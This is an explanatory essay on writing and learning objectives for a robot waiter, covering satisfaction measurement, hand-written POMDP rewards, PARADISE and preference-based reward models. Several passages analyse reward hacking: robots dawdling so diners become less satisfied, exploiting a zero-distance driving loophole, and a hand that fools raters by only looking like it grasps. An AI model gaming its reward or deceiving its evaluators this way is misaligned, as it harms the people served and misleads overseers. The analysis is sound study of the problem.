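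Much of this dispute is about what "reliably" means. Both sides can accept that people smile more when they are happy, as Barrett and colleagues do. But a designer needs to know whether camera footage is enough to judge how a particular diner feels, and a correlation of .30 is weak for that purpose. By the same calculation as for tips, someone who guesses that the more expressive of two people is the happier one will be right about 60% of the time. That is still better than using tips to guess which of two tables rated its service higher, which is right about 54% of the time at Lynn's correlation of .11. The true correlation between expression and happiness is probably somewhat higher than .30, because unreliable measures of emotion lower the observed one.

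The designer also needs to know how often people smile when they aren't happy, which most studies don't report. Suppose half of all diners are happy, and a camera catches a smile on 20% of happy diners and 10% of the others. Seeing a smile then raises the chance that a diner is happy from 50% to 67%, and not seeing one lowers it only to 47%. If unhappy diners smile out of politeness as often as happy diners smile, the designer can't use smiles to distinguish them.

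People in restaurants often smile out of politeness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a "Duchenne" smile, which involves the eyes as well as the mouth and is supposed to be a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. A robot that comes to a table may also be an audience, in which case diners would smile more than their enjoyment of the meal warrants.

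Anger can barely show on a person's face. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported more anger in the condition designed to make them angry, but the facial data showed no significant difference in anger between conditions. Their faces showed about as much joy in the anger condition as in the joy condition. Facial data could therefore miss a diner's fury about cold soup.

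Better software may help. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found twelve dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences, so a scheme of six basic expressions may be too crude. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and colleagues propose adding body movements, head movements and the voice. But designers should test such systems on spontaneous expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, note that researchers have traditionally used posed expressions, which Barrett and colleagues found match the textbook versions more closely than spontaneous ones do. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports that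 software typically identifies the right emotion in spontaneous expressions 50–70% of the time, and people 15–65%.

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people produce expressions in largely universal ways. In one of the exceptions, students watched stressful videos with a high-status experimenter in the room. Japanese students masked their feelings with a smile, while American students kept the same expressions. A designer who compares users' smiles across the two countries may therefore be measuring differences in manners rather than in how people feel.

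Barrett and colleagues explain that testing whether a face reveals an emotion requires another measure of that emotion, usually people's own reports or an observer's judgment. A designer who replaced a questionnaire with a camera would therefore have to validate the camera against the same sort of ratings it was meant to replace.

### One score for a table of four

A designer who could perfectly measure each diner's satisfaction would still have four numbers to combine for a table of four. Tips come mainly from whoever pays the bill, so a robot that learns from tips has an incentive to please the host and ignore the guests.

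Averaging the diners' scores can hide one person's bad experience. A table with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 has the same average as one where everybody gives a 7, but the first table may include someone the robot has humiliated. If the designer uses the lowest score instead, one diner who hates robots will determine the table's score, whatever the robot does for the other three. Adding up the scores favours large parties, while giving each table's average equal weight means that each member of a couple counts four times as much as each member of a party of eight.

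Averaging also treats the steps on the scale as equal. Suppose one table of diners gives ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 on a five-point scale, for an average of 3, and another gives 3, 3, 3 and 2, for an average of 2.75. If the designer decides that a 1 is a disaster and should count as −3, the first table's average falls to 1 and the order reverses. The diners' ratings don't determine how bad a 1 is, or whether one person's 4 means the same as another's.

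When four diners give different ratings, they may all be right, since one wanted jokes and another wanted to be left alone. Averaging their ratings removes this difference as if it were error. Four ratings are more reliable than one when they come from mystery shoppers judging the same service, because their disagreement is mostly error.

Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure a concept from disputes about what it means, and argue that people should openly debate disputes about meaning as questions of values. Whether to use the average or the minimum is a dispute about meaning, and the owner should settle it because the choice determines whether a table can count as well served when one guest is miserable.

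### Is satisfaction just what the survey records?

An owner may instead define satisfaction as the survey score. This is operationalism, the view that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, and it had serious defenders in psychology. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its specific criterion. The view is attractive because everyone knows what the number means, and nobody can excuse a bad score by appealing to a satisfaction that no one has observed.

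Cronbach and Meehl reply with the example of hunger. An experimenter could define it as the time since an animal last ate, but an animal that has been running needs food sooner than one that has been asleep. Anyone who sees this as a flaw in the definition already uses "hunger" to mean more than hours without food. In the same way, if satisfaction is just the survey score, a robot can satisfy diners by refusing to bring the bill until they tap five stars, and few owners would accept that.

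Constructs don't have to stay vague. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then turned out to give more regular results, and physicists worked out a theory that explained why. People now trust the thermometer over their skin, and it can correct the skin only because temperature isn't simply what the skin feels.

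A more careful operationalist could drop the definition and keep only the predictions. If survey scores predict return visits, the owner can use them without any theory of satisfaction, as long as conditions stay the same. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that people who use tests usually have to make predictions about new situations. Scores that predicted return visits when diners filled in the survey at home may not predict them when the robot waits beside the table for an answer, depending on what the scores were measuring.

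## Writing the objective by hand

A designer who can't measure satisfaction well can still write an objective based on it. The designer assumes how satisfaction rises and falls, has the robot track it by calculation, and assigns a number to each action the robot might take in response. Mohseni-Kabir, Veloso and Likhachev (2020) did this for a robot waiter in a simulated restaurant in *Efficient Robot Planning for Achieving Multiple Independent Partially Observable Tasks*. They published the formula, so anyone can work out what behaviour it encourages.

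### Planning around a quantity the robot can't see

Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a decision problem in which the agent can't see some of the relevant facts. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how things got there.

For each table, the state includes how full the plates and glasses are, how far along the cooking is, how long the party has been waiting, and which of eight requests the party has reached, from wanting the menu to needing the table cleaned. The robot can see all of this and its own position, but not the party's satisfaction, which is a whole number from 0 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The robot can drive to a table, serve whatever the party is waiting for, tell the party that the food isn't ready or that the robot will be back later, or do nothing.

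In a restaurant with one table, a waiting party loses one point of satisfaction per time step, and somewhat more if it is waiting for food. Each service has a 60% chance of raising satisfaction by one point and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Satisfaction can't rise above 5. When it is at 0, the chance of an increase is only 30%, because the designers assumed very unhappy people are harder to win back.

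The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each of the six possible values. After taking action a and observing z, it updates the belief b as follows:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, O is the probability of observing z in the new state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot is sure that a party is at 3, and serves it. The party is now at 4 with probability 60% and at 3 with probability 40%. If the party then waits long enough to lose a point, the robot's belief becomes 60% for 3 and 40% for 2. Now someone at the table looks around for a waiter. If 80% of parties at 2 do this but only 20% of parties at 3 do, the probability that this party is at 2 rises from 40% to 73%.

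The simulated robot never got a clue like that. It could observe everything except the diners' satisfaction, but nothing it observed depended on satisfaction, so its belief about their satisfaction came entirely from the designers' percentages. Real diners do give clues. In *Modeling Human Need for Attention and Interruptibility in Restaurant Scenarios*, Taylor, Kaufman and colleagues aim to estimate from webcam footage of a bar how much a table needs a waiter and whether a waiter may interrupt. They extract people's posture, head position and facial movements, and the objects on the table, but they have no record of how needy anyone was. They plan to assume instead, among other things, that the table a waiter visits is the neediest one in view, though they know that waiters get distracted and miss things.

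The clues people give human waiters may not carry over to robots either. *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots* (2025) asked people to signal their intentions to four kinds of robot waiter, including a humanlike and a flying robot. The robot's shape affected where people made their signals, so a designer may have to re-estimate O for each new robot model.

To choose an action, the robot considers every sequence of actions and observations up to a few steps ahead, calculates the expected total reward, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. The number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of tables. With twelve tables there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations of satisfaction levels alone. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues noticed that within four steps the robot can attend to only two tables, so it can solve the problem for every pair of tables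 and pick the best answer. In their simulations this earned about as much reward as planning for the whole restaurant at once, and took far less time. The comparison used the reward the designers wrote and involved no diners, so we can't tell from it whether the objective was a good one.

### What the reward pays for

The reward has three parts:

- Serving a party earns 5 × (5 − s′ + 1), where s′ is the party's satisfaction after the service.
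- Driving to a table costs a third of the distance.
- Any other action costs 2ᵗ if it leaves the party at 0, 1.7ᵗ at 1 and 1.4ᵗ at 2, where t is the number of steps since the party's request, up to a maximum of 10. At 3 or above there is no charge, and there is a bonus of 1 if satisfaction has gone up.

The charges grow exponentially with t. The table below combines the formula with the rules for satisfaction. For example, serving a party with a satisfaction of 3 moves it to 4 with probability 60%, which yields 10, and leaves it at 3 with probability 40%, which yields 15, so the expected value is 12.

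| Satisfaction | Expected pay for serving a party at this level | Charge for leaving a party at this level, t = 3 | Charge for leaving a party at this level, t = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 2.7 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 4.9 | 202 |
| 0 | 28.5 | 8 | 1,024 |

Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues wanted a robot waiter that divides its time between several tables to give priority to unsatisfied customers, so they gave it more reward for serving them. In an example with five tables, the robot does roughly what a good waiter would do. It first serves a party that has waited eight steps and is less satisfied than the others, then goes to a party that is about to become very unsatisfied. After that, it serves a party whose food is ready and tells another that its food isn't ready yet.

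Now suppose it is a quiet evening. There is one party, at satisfaction 5, with one request for something other than food. The robot is already at the table, has nothing else to do and plans at least three steps ahead. If it serves the party now, it earns 5. If it does nothing for two steps, satisfaction falls to 3 at no charge, and serving then earns 12 on average. The discount factor γ shrinks the later payment to 12γ², so waiting pays whenever

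12γ² > 5, or γ² > 5/12, or γ > 0.65 (approximately).

Discount factors in practice are usually well above that. In *Theory and Analysis of Optimal Planning over Long and Infinite Horizons*, Mohseni-Kabir, Veloso and Likhachev (2021) set γ to 1 whenever the robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With γ = 1, waiting a third step is even better, because the penalty is at most 2.7 and the expected reward for serving rises from 12 to 17. A robot that looked only one step ahead would serve the party immediately, since 5 is more than 0, so planning further ahead makes the service worse in this case.

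The same thing happens over a whole meal. Between bringing the menu and bringing the bill, the robot serves a party five times. If we ignore cooking and eating time, serving a party that stays at 5 earns 25 in total. A robot that always waits until the party has dropped to 3 earns 60 on average and never incurs a charge.

The formula also seems to have a loophole. The waiting penalty doesn't apply to driving, and driving carries no penalty if the distance is zero. If the simulator lets the robot "go to" the table where it already is, the robot can do this repeatedly while the party sinks to 0, and then receive an average of 28.5 for serving it. A programmer could easily forbid these trips, but only after anticipating them.

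A less obvious problem is that the reward depends on satisfaction after the service. When the robot serves a party at 3, it gets 10 if the party is pleased and 15 if it isn't. This does no harm as long as the robot has only one way of serving. But suppose a designer later lets it choose between friendly service, which pleases people 60% of the time, and curt service, which pleases them 20% of the time. The robot then gets an average reward of 12 for friendly service and 14 for curt service.

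These flaws could easily go unnoticed in a busy restaurant, where a robot that idles at one table usually misses out on reward at another. All the simulations had at least two tables.

### Paying at the door instead

The owner's original idea of a tip avoids some of this. Suppose each party tips $1 per point of satisfaction when it leaves. On the quiet evening, serving immediately earns $5. Waiting two steps before serving earns $3.60 on average, because the party's satisfaction ends up at 4 with probability 60% and at 3 with probability 40%. The robot now has a reason to be prompt, and it always earns more by pleasing people than by failing to please them.

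But the tip depends only on how the party feels at the end. If the robot lets a party slip to 3 before bringing the menu but is prompt from then on, the party has a 91% chance of being back at 5 once it has the bill (again ignoring cooking and eating time). So the tip gives the robot little reason to hurry at the start of the meal.

Maximizing tips also reverses the priority that Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues wanted. Suppose a miserable party at 0 and a contented party at 3 are both about to leave, and the robot has time to serve only one. Serving the miserable party raises the expected tip by 30 cents, and serving the contented one raises it by 60 cents. A robot that maximizes tips will therefore serve the contented party, because the miserable one is harder to cheer up. The hand-written reward gives 28.5 for serving the miserable party and 12 for serving the contented one.

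A designer can get both promptness and the right priority by making each added point of final satisfaction worth less than the one before. If going from 0 to 1 is worth more than twice as much as going from 3 to 4, the robot will help the miserable party first, and it still gains nothing by making anyone less happy at the end. The neglected menu is harder to fix. The designer could score satisfaction at every time step instead of only at departure, but then the robot would score higher the longer a party stayed, giving it a reason to be slow with the bill.

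### How one number sets a robot's manners

The restaurant reward has many parts, but a single number can make a robot pushy or shy. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) put a humanoid robot called Pepper in places such as a cafeteria and a department's reception area for 14 days. It could wait, look at people, wave or offer a handshake, and a touch sensor detected whether anyone took its hand. The reward was 1 for a successful handshake, −0.1 for an unsuccessful one and 0 for everything else.

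From this very simple reward, the robot learned to wait when someone was working on a laptop, had their hands full or was walking away, even though nobody wrote a rule about laptops. Three volunteers judged the robot's choices in recorded scenes that it hadn't seen in training. By majority vote, it chose the right action 95.3% of the time.

Qureshi and colleagues then trained five versions with different penalties for a failed handshake: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. With no penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to. A short calculation shows why. If the penalty is c and the person will take the robot's hand with probability p, offering it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The thresholds for the five penalties are therefore 0%, 9%, 17%, 33% and 50%. (This leaves out later rewards, such as the chance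 that a wave now leads to a handshake in a minute.)

The penalty of 0.1 did best when the volunteers judged the five versions. By the calculation above, a robot with that penalty will offer its hand to people who are 90% likely to ignore it. An ignored handshake from a robot may not bother people much, even if the behaviour sounds rude. The right penalty would have been hard to guess in advance. Qureshi and colleagues found 0.1 by testing several values, and the best one could still lie between those they tried. The volunteers also saw only images of the scenes, so we can't tell from their verdicts how the people who met the robot felt. The sensor data doesn't help either, because the sensor registers a reluctant handshake as a success.

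A waiter spends much of its time moving around people, and designers have put numbers on that too. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, studied a wheeled robot whose path crosses a person's. The robot's objective adds up four kinds of cost:

- its own effort, and how far it still is from its goal
- the same two quantities for the person, as a measure of the person's comfort
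- closeness to the person
- a fixed price for each message it sends, because too many would annoy or distract people.

The closeness cost at each moment is exp(−d²/D²), where d is the distance between robot and person and D sets the size of the person's private space. The cost is 1 at d = 0, 0.37 at d = D and 0.02 at d = 2D, so the robot avoids coming close, but no distance is forbidden. However, the cost ignores the direction of approach. Research that *One Soy Latte for Daniel* cites suggests that people prefer a robot to approach from the side, and can find a direct approach from the front uncomfortable or even threatening. A robot waiter with only this cost might therefore frighten people even if it kept a perfect distance.

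In simulation, the relative weight of the robot's costs and the person's costs determined who gave way. The robot was submissive when the person's costs counted much more and aggressive when its own did. Even with equal weights, the robot tended to give way, because it was usually slower than the person and letting the person go first was often more efficient.

The penalty on messages led to something like tact. The robot sent a message only when it wasn't clear who should go first, and stayed silent when the person would have worked it out anyway. Suppose an awkward standoff in the aisle has a penalty of 10, and a message reduces its probability from 30% to 5%. The message reduces the average penalty from standoffs by 2.5, so the robot sends it if the penalty for a message is lower than that. If the probability is only 4% without a message, sending one can't reduce the average by more than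 0.4. A robot waiter could use the same rule to decide when to ask if everything is all right. It will pester people if the message penalty is too low, and approach them from behind without speaking if the penalty is too high.

Che and colleagues tested two settings on 12 people, who felt the robot's messages as vibrations from a wearable device. One setting weighted the person's costs twice as heavily as the robot's, and the other weighted the robot's five times as heavily as the person's. When the robot was going to give way, people walked in front of it more than 90% of the time if it planned both its movements and its messages, but only 33% of the time if it merely avoided collisions. They rated their trust in the planning robot at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for the one that only avoided collisions. This is good evidence that the messages helped, though the study is small. It doesn't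 show which weights are better, because each session mixed the two settings and participants gave only one trust rating per session. People may be happy to let a robot go first as long as they know that it will.

### What the designer has to know already

A great advantage of hand-written objectives is that people can read them. Anyone who has the restaurant formula can discover that it rewards the robot for dawdling, without building a robot or trying it on diners. The designer can also turn each discovery into a test, such as that prompt service should always score higher than the same service two steps later, or that friendly service should score higher than curt service. If a formula fails a test, the designer can see which term is responsible and change it, but the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of.

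Writing a reward also takes less work than writing out the behaviour. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) point out that hand-coding rules is laborious when people's needs and preferences keep changing, and that rules for complex interactions are hard to write at all. With a reward, the designer states the goal and the robot works out how to reach it, as the handshake robot did with people on laptops. The choice of reward is crucial because the robot may work out a behaviour the designer didn't intend.

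To write a good objective by hand, the designer needs to know which factors matter. The restaurant model has no variable for noise, tone of voice or spilled soup. Leaving a factor out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so a robot with this objective would bang down every plate if that saved a step.

The designer also has to choose the weights. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues say that they "engineered" their numbers to get a sensible and interesting policy, in which the robot moves between tables. With too large a penalty for driving, they note, the robot would stay where it was even if customers at other tables were very unsatisfied. This is a reasonable way to choose weights, but it makes the designers' own sense of how a waiter should behave the real standard, and the formula captures that standard only in the situations they checked. A robot could be built to treat the formula as fallible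 evidence of what its designers wanted, but this one optimizes the formula as written.

Finally, the designer has to know how people react, and some of the model's assumptions about this are odd. A party that orders at satisfaction 5 drops to about 1 by the time its food is ready, although most people expect cooking to take a while. Patience also depends on the size of the restaurant. With twelve tables, a party loses a point every twelve steps instead of every step. This gives the robot time to get around, but there is no obvious reason why real diners would be more patient in a larger restaurant. The model also treats the tables as independent, whereas real diners tend to notice when people who arrived after them get their food first.

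Errors like these matter more because satisfaction is hidden. If the designer is wrong about how long the cooking takes, the robot will see the food arrive late, but nothing this robot sees will contradict a wrong belief about how much people mind waiting. The doctoral thesis *Robot Planning for Achieving Multiple Independent Tasks with Discrepancies* (Mohseni-Kabir, 2021) develops ways to plan with a model that may be wrong by adding alternative hypotheses to it, and tests them in the restaurant setting. But a robot can choose between hypotheses about satisfaction only if it observes something that depends on satisfaction. The simplest way to get such evidence is to ask the diners for ratings, which the designer can also use to estimate the weights instead of guessing them.

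## Fitting the objective to people's ratings

Suppose diners rate the robot after each meal, and its logs record how long they waited, how many dishes it got wrong and how often it asked them to repeat themselves. The designer can then use regression, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of these quantities that best predicts the ratings. The weights show how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one wrong dish. A designer who writes the objective by hand has to guess that number.

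### How PARADISE works

The best-known version of this idea comes from research on telephone agents. Two agents gave out Italian train times. One checked what it had heard with yes-or-no questions, so it made fewer mistakes but its calls took about twice as long. Nobody could say which agent was better without knowing how much callers cared about accuracy compared with speed. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed working this out from users' own ratings:

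1. Give people tasks with known right answers, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano.
2. After each call, ask them how satisfied they were.
3. Measure how well the call succeeded and what it cost, for example in time or in utterances spent correcting misunderstandings.
4. Put these measures on a common scale.
5. Use regression to find the weights that best predict satisfaction, drop the measures that don't contribute significantly, and fit the rest again.

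The result is a performance function:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

κ (kappa) measures success, each cᵢ is a measure that should be low, such as seconds or utterances, and α and the wᵢ are the fitted weights. κ corrects for lucky guesses. It equals (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details the agent got right and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. N subtracts the average from a measure and divides by the standard deviation, which puts seconds, utterances and κ on the same scale.

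Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on 16 users. The regression gives

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

where repairs are the utterances spent correcting misunderstandings. In these data κ averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and repairs average 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3. One user got everything right with half a repair (an utterance that also did something else counts as half). That call scores 0.40 × 0.71 + 0.78 × 1.46, or about 1.4. Another user got most details wrong after 30 repairs, and that call scores about −1.4. The more careful agent has the higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66, but it needs 27 repairs per call against 10, so the quicker agent comes out ahead.

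Once the designer has the weights, the agent's logs are enough to predict satisfaction without a survey. A year later, Walker, Litman and colleagues suggested in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* that the function could also serve as a reward.

But an agent trained on the function above would learn to leave some mistakes uncorrected. Each call has four details to get right. Getting one wrong lowers κ from 1 to 0.73, which reduces performance by 0.31 points, while five repairs reduce it by 0.32. The agent therefore scores higher by leaving a caller with a train from the wrong city than by using five utterances to fix the mistake. A robot waiter with these weights would bring the wrong dish if clarifying the order took too long. The data are invented, but real ratings could produce the same trade-off, especially if people give them before they discover the mistake.

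### Robots that serve drinks

In *Two People Walk Into a Bar*, Foster, Gaschler and colleagues (2012) applied the method to a robot bartender. Each of 31 people ordered a drink three times: alone, with a bystander present, and with a second customer who also wanted a drink. The robot served 104 of the 109 customers it identified as wanting attention. Task success and efficiency most influenced people's opinions. With only one customer to serve, people gave higher ratings when the robot took fewer speaking turns, and this explained 21–25% of the variance in ratings. With two customers, ratings were higher when the second one also got a drink, but the function explained only 10% of the variance.

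Task success doesn't appear in the function for people who ordered alone because all 31 of them got a drink, and regression can't find a weight for something that never varies. They may still have cared about getting one. The data also can't show what the robot's politeness was worth. The designers had programmed it to tell a second customer "One moment, please" instead of interrupting the first order, and there was no rude version for comparison.

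The weights also depend on which question the designer asks. The function for how safe people felt gives a positive weight to longer transactions, whereas people who ordered from the robot on their own preferred it to take fewer turns. The same function gives a negative weight to serving the second customer, so a robot that maximised perceived safety would prolong transactions and leave that customer unserved.

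This odd result may be partly noise. Even if k measures are unrelated to the ratings of n people, a regression on them will explain k/(n − 1) of the variance on average. The safety function was fitted with seven measures and 31 people, so irrelevant measures would explain about 23% of the variance, compared with the 31% it explains. The result for the number of turns is more reliable, since a single irrelevant measure would explain only about 3%.

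In a longer study, *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) put a talking robot barista in a university common room for six weeks. After each drink, the robot asked the customer for a rating from 1 to 10. Data about the interaction alone, such as its length and whether the coffee was right, didn't produce an effective model of the ratings. When the researchers added facts about the customers, the model explained 34% of the variance in ratings across 112 interactions. Getting the right coffee had the largest standardised weight, 0.27. The customer's gender had nearly as large a weight, 0.25, with women more satisfied than men. Younger people, people with more positive attitudes to robots and people who drank less coffee also gave higher ratings.

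The robot can't change any of these traits, but it may be able to choose which customers it serves, just as a robot that works for tips may favour customers who look generous. A designer should therefore include customers' traits in the regression, so that they don't distort the other weights, but leave them out of the reward.

### Satisfied people with wrong answers

People can also be satisfied when the task goes badly. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) studied 76 phone calls in which people asked human librarians for books. Two annotators listened to the calls and rated each caller's satisfaction. In the least successful call, the librarian identified only 62.5% of the books, but the annotators rated the caller's satisfaction at 4.7 out of 5, the highest score for any call.

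Success and costs alone didn't predict satisfaction well. Success mattered in the 50 calls that Passonneau and colleagues used to build their model, but not in the 26 they set aside for testing. In the test calls, it mattered instead how often the two people talked at the same time outside the book requests, which may be a sign of rapport. The model's 15 measures explained 79% of the variance in the test calls, but 15 irrelevant measures would explain about 60% of the variance in 26 calls. The annotators also guessed how callers felt, so they may have given too much credit to a friendly tone.

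The weights can also change when the agent changes. *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) reports two experiments on a telephone weather service, with 76 and 68 users. A person did the speech recognition in both. In the first, a person also chose the replies, while in the second, software chose them and steered callers towards information that was available. The two functions fitted to users' ratings of how well the service handled the conversation had no measure in common. In the first experiment, users were dissatisfied mainly because they heard that the information they requested wasn't available, but in the second this measure no longer mattered. So the weights partly describe the faults of the version that people rated, and the function may be out of date once a designer fixes the worst fault.

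Hajdinjak and Mihelič also object to adding up all the answers in the satisfaction survey, because questions about the voice, the pace and future use may not measure the same thing. The problem of validity therefore also applies to the total score, which the regression is fitted to as the true measure of satisfaction.

*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) takes a more favourable view of PARADISE, concluding that it can both predict ratings and identify what influences them. But the survey also describes a different model that predicted task success with 94.7% accuracy and users' ratings with only 34.4%.

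*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows how far people's ratings of a coding assistant can differ from its accuracy. In the study, programmers used GitHub Copilot to check whether medical-records software met privacy requirements. For each requirement, Copilot had to say how well the software met it, explain why and point to the relevant code. The programmers agreed with 91–94% of its answers.

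Two experts had worked out the right answers in advance. Measured against those answers, the assistant's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.38 and its code locations 0.20. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of both wrong answers and missed ones. The assistant's explanations scored 0.52 for similarity to the experts' explanations. These scores are low, although they aren't percentages of correct answers and so can't be subtracted from 94%. In one case, a participant strongly agreed with an answer that cited code for resetting passwords, when the requirement was about creating them.

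Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then fitted a PARADISE function to 32 of the conversations:

Satisfaction = −0.58 × N(words per response) − 0.49 × N(information-giving turns) + 0.42 × N(proactive turns)

Users were more satisfied when the assistant was brief and took the initiative. Task success dropped out of the function fitted to their ratings. The researchers warn designers not to optimise an agent on this function, because doing so would make its wrong answers more convincing without making it right more often.

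The warning is sound, but the function is weakly supported. The researchers started with 21 measures that together explained 73% of the variance. With only 32 conversations, 21 irrelevant measures would explain about 68% by chance. Task success was the last measure they removed, with a p-value of .13. In so small a sample, a measure needed a standardised weight above about 0.34 to be kept, so correctness may well have had a moderate effect on satisfaction that the study couldn't detect. The gap between the programmers' agreement and the experts' answers is the stronger reason to heed the warning, because it doesn't depend on the regression.

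### Comparisons instead of ratings

PARADISE needs a designer to choose the measures in advance, whereas a reward model can work directly from recordings of what the agent did. A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict how people would score a behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained such models by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent and asking which was better. They found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

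To turn choices into rewards, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the rating system for chess players. The reward model gives each clip a total reward R, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If clip A has a total reward of 2 and clip B a total reward of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The loss here is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so surprising choices change the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which prevents a few mistakes from distorting the rewards.

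The agent practises with the current reward model while people improve that model by comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the resulting flips were less elegant, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

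The designer of a robot waiter could collect comparisons in the same way, by asking people which of two robots approached the table better. But the clips in these experiments lasted only one or two seconds. A clip that short can show whether the robot put the plate down gently, but not whether it had ignored the table for the previous twenty minutes.

Comparisons also don't show how good anything is in absolute terms. Adding 100 to the reward of both clips leaves the prediction unchanged. If raters only compare a robot spilling a little soup with one spilling a lot, the model learns that a little is better, but not that both are unacceptable.

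Differences in taste cause another problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a waiter that tells jokes and 40% prefer a quiet one. The reward model fits this split by making the reward for joking higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that maximises the reward then tells jokes at every table, unless the model's input shows which diners want quiet.

Researchers still train reward models on comparisons, though not always with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that processes two videos together instead of scoring each separately. In tests on data unlike its training data, this raised a measure of how well it ranked the robots' attempts from 0.33 to 0.66. The model compares how well the robots followed the kind of instruction an owner might give, so whether it detects bad manners depends on whether the instruction mentions them.

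### AI models as raters

Human raters get tired and have to be paid, so a designer may want an AI model to do the rating. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can describe a restaurant scene and suggest what the robot should do. To judge whether diners welcomed the robot approaching them, such a model first has to interpret their behavior correctly.

*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested this on clips of people near a robot. The model described each person's behaviour, inferred what the person wanted and chose an action for the robot. An expert who checked its work judged 65 of 108 descriptions (60%) accurate. Two ways of having the model check its own answers both reached the same figure, although they succeeded on different clips.

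When the model was very uncertain, it could have the robot "probe", which the expert counted as correct if the scene really was ambiguous. The expert approved 5 of 11 probes with one method and 10 of 22 with the other, so in about half of these cases the model had missed a clear signal from the person.

Only one expert did the checking, so it's hard to know how good 60% is. If two experts would agree on just 70% of the clips, the model isn't much worse than a person. If they would agree on 95%, it isn't ready to be used as a judge.

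*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) compared Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, on recordings of real encounters between people and robots. Gemini Robotics-ER was better at detecting errors and competence, but worse at detailed social judgements. Weiner and Korpan suggest that models may handle visible cues differently from questions that require inferring someone's internal state. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these results may be weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

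Even a judge model that usually agrees with people can be a bad source of reward if its mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of meals, but if the judge always scores a polite smile as enthusiasm, the robot will learn to get polite smiles. Weiner and Korpan point out that a shared model can also spread the same error to many robots. If a restaurant chain used this judge everywhere, the robots in every branch would learn to get polite smiles.

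### Why a fitted objective can be wrong

A designer who finds that a robot scores well but serves badly needs to know what went wrong, because the remedies differ.

Sometimes raters can't see what matters. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare videos. The hand learned to move in front of the object, which only looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The raters were trying to reward the right thing, but they couldn't judge depth. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. Similarly, a diner can't see that the robot dropped the bread on the kitchen floor and put it back on the plate. Asking more diners wouldn't help, but a camera in the kitchen might.

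In other cases, the raters see everything but value something other than the designer's target. The library caller knew which books the librarian hadn't found and still seemed happy. Giving raters more information wouldn't change such a rating. If the owner cares about correct orders, the designer has to measure them separately from satisfaction.

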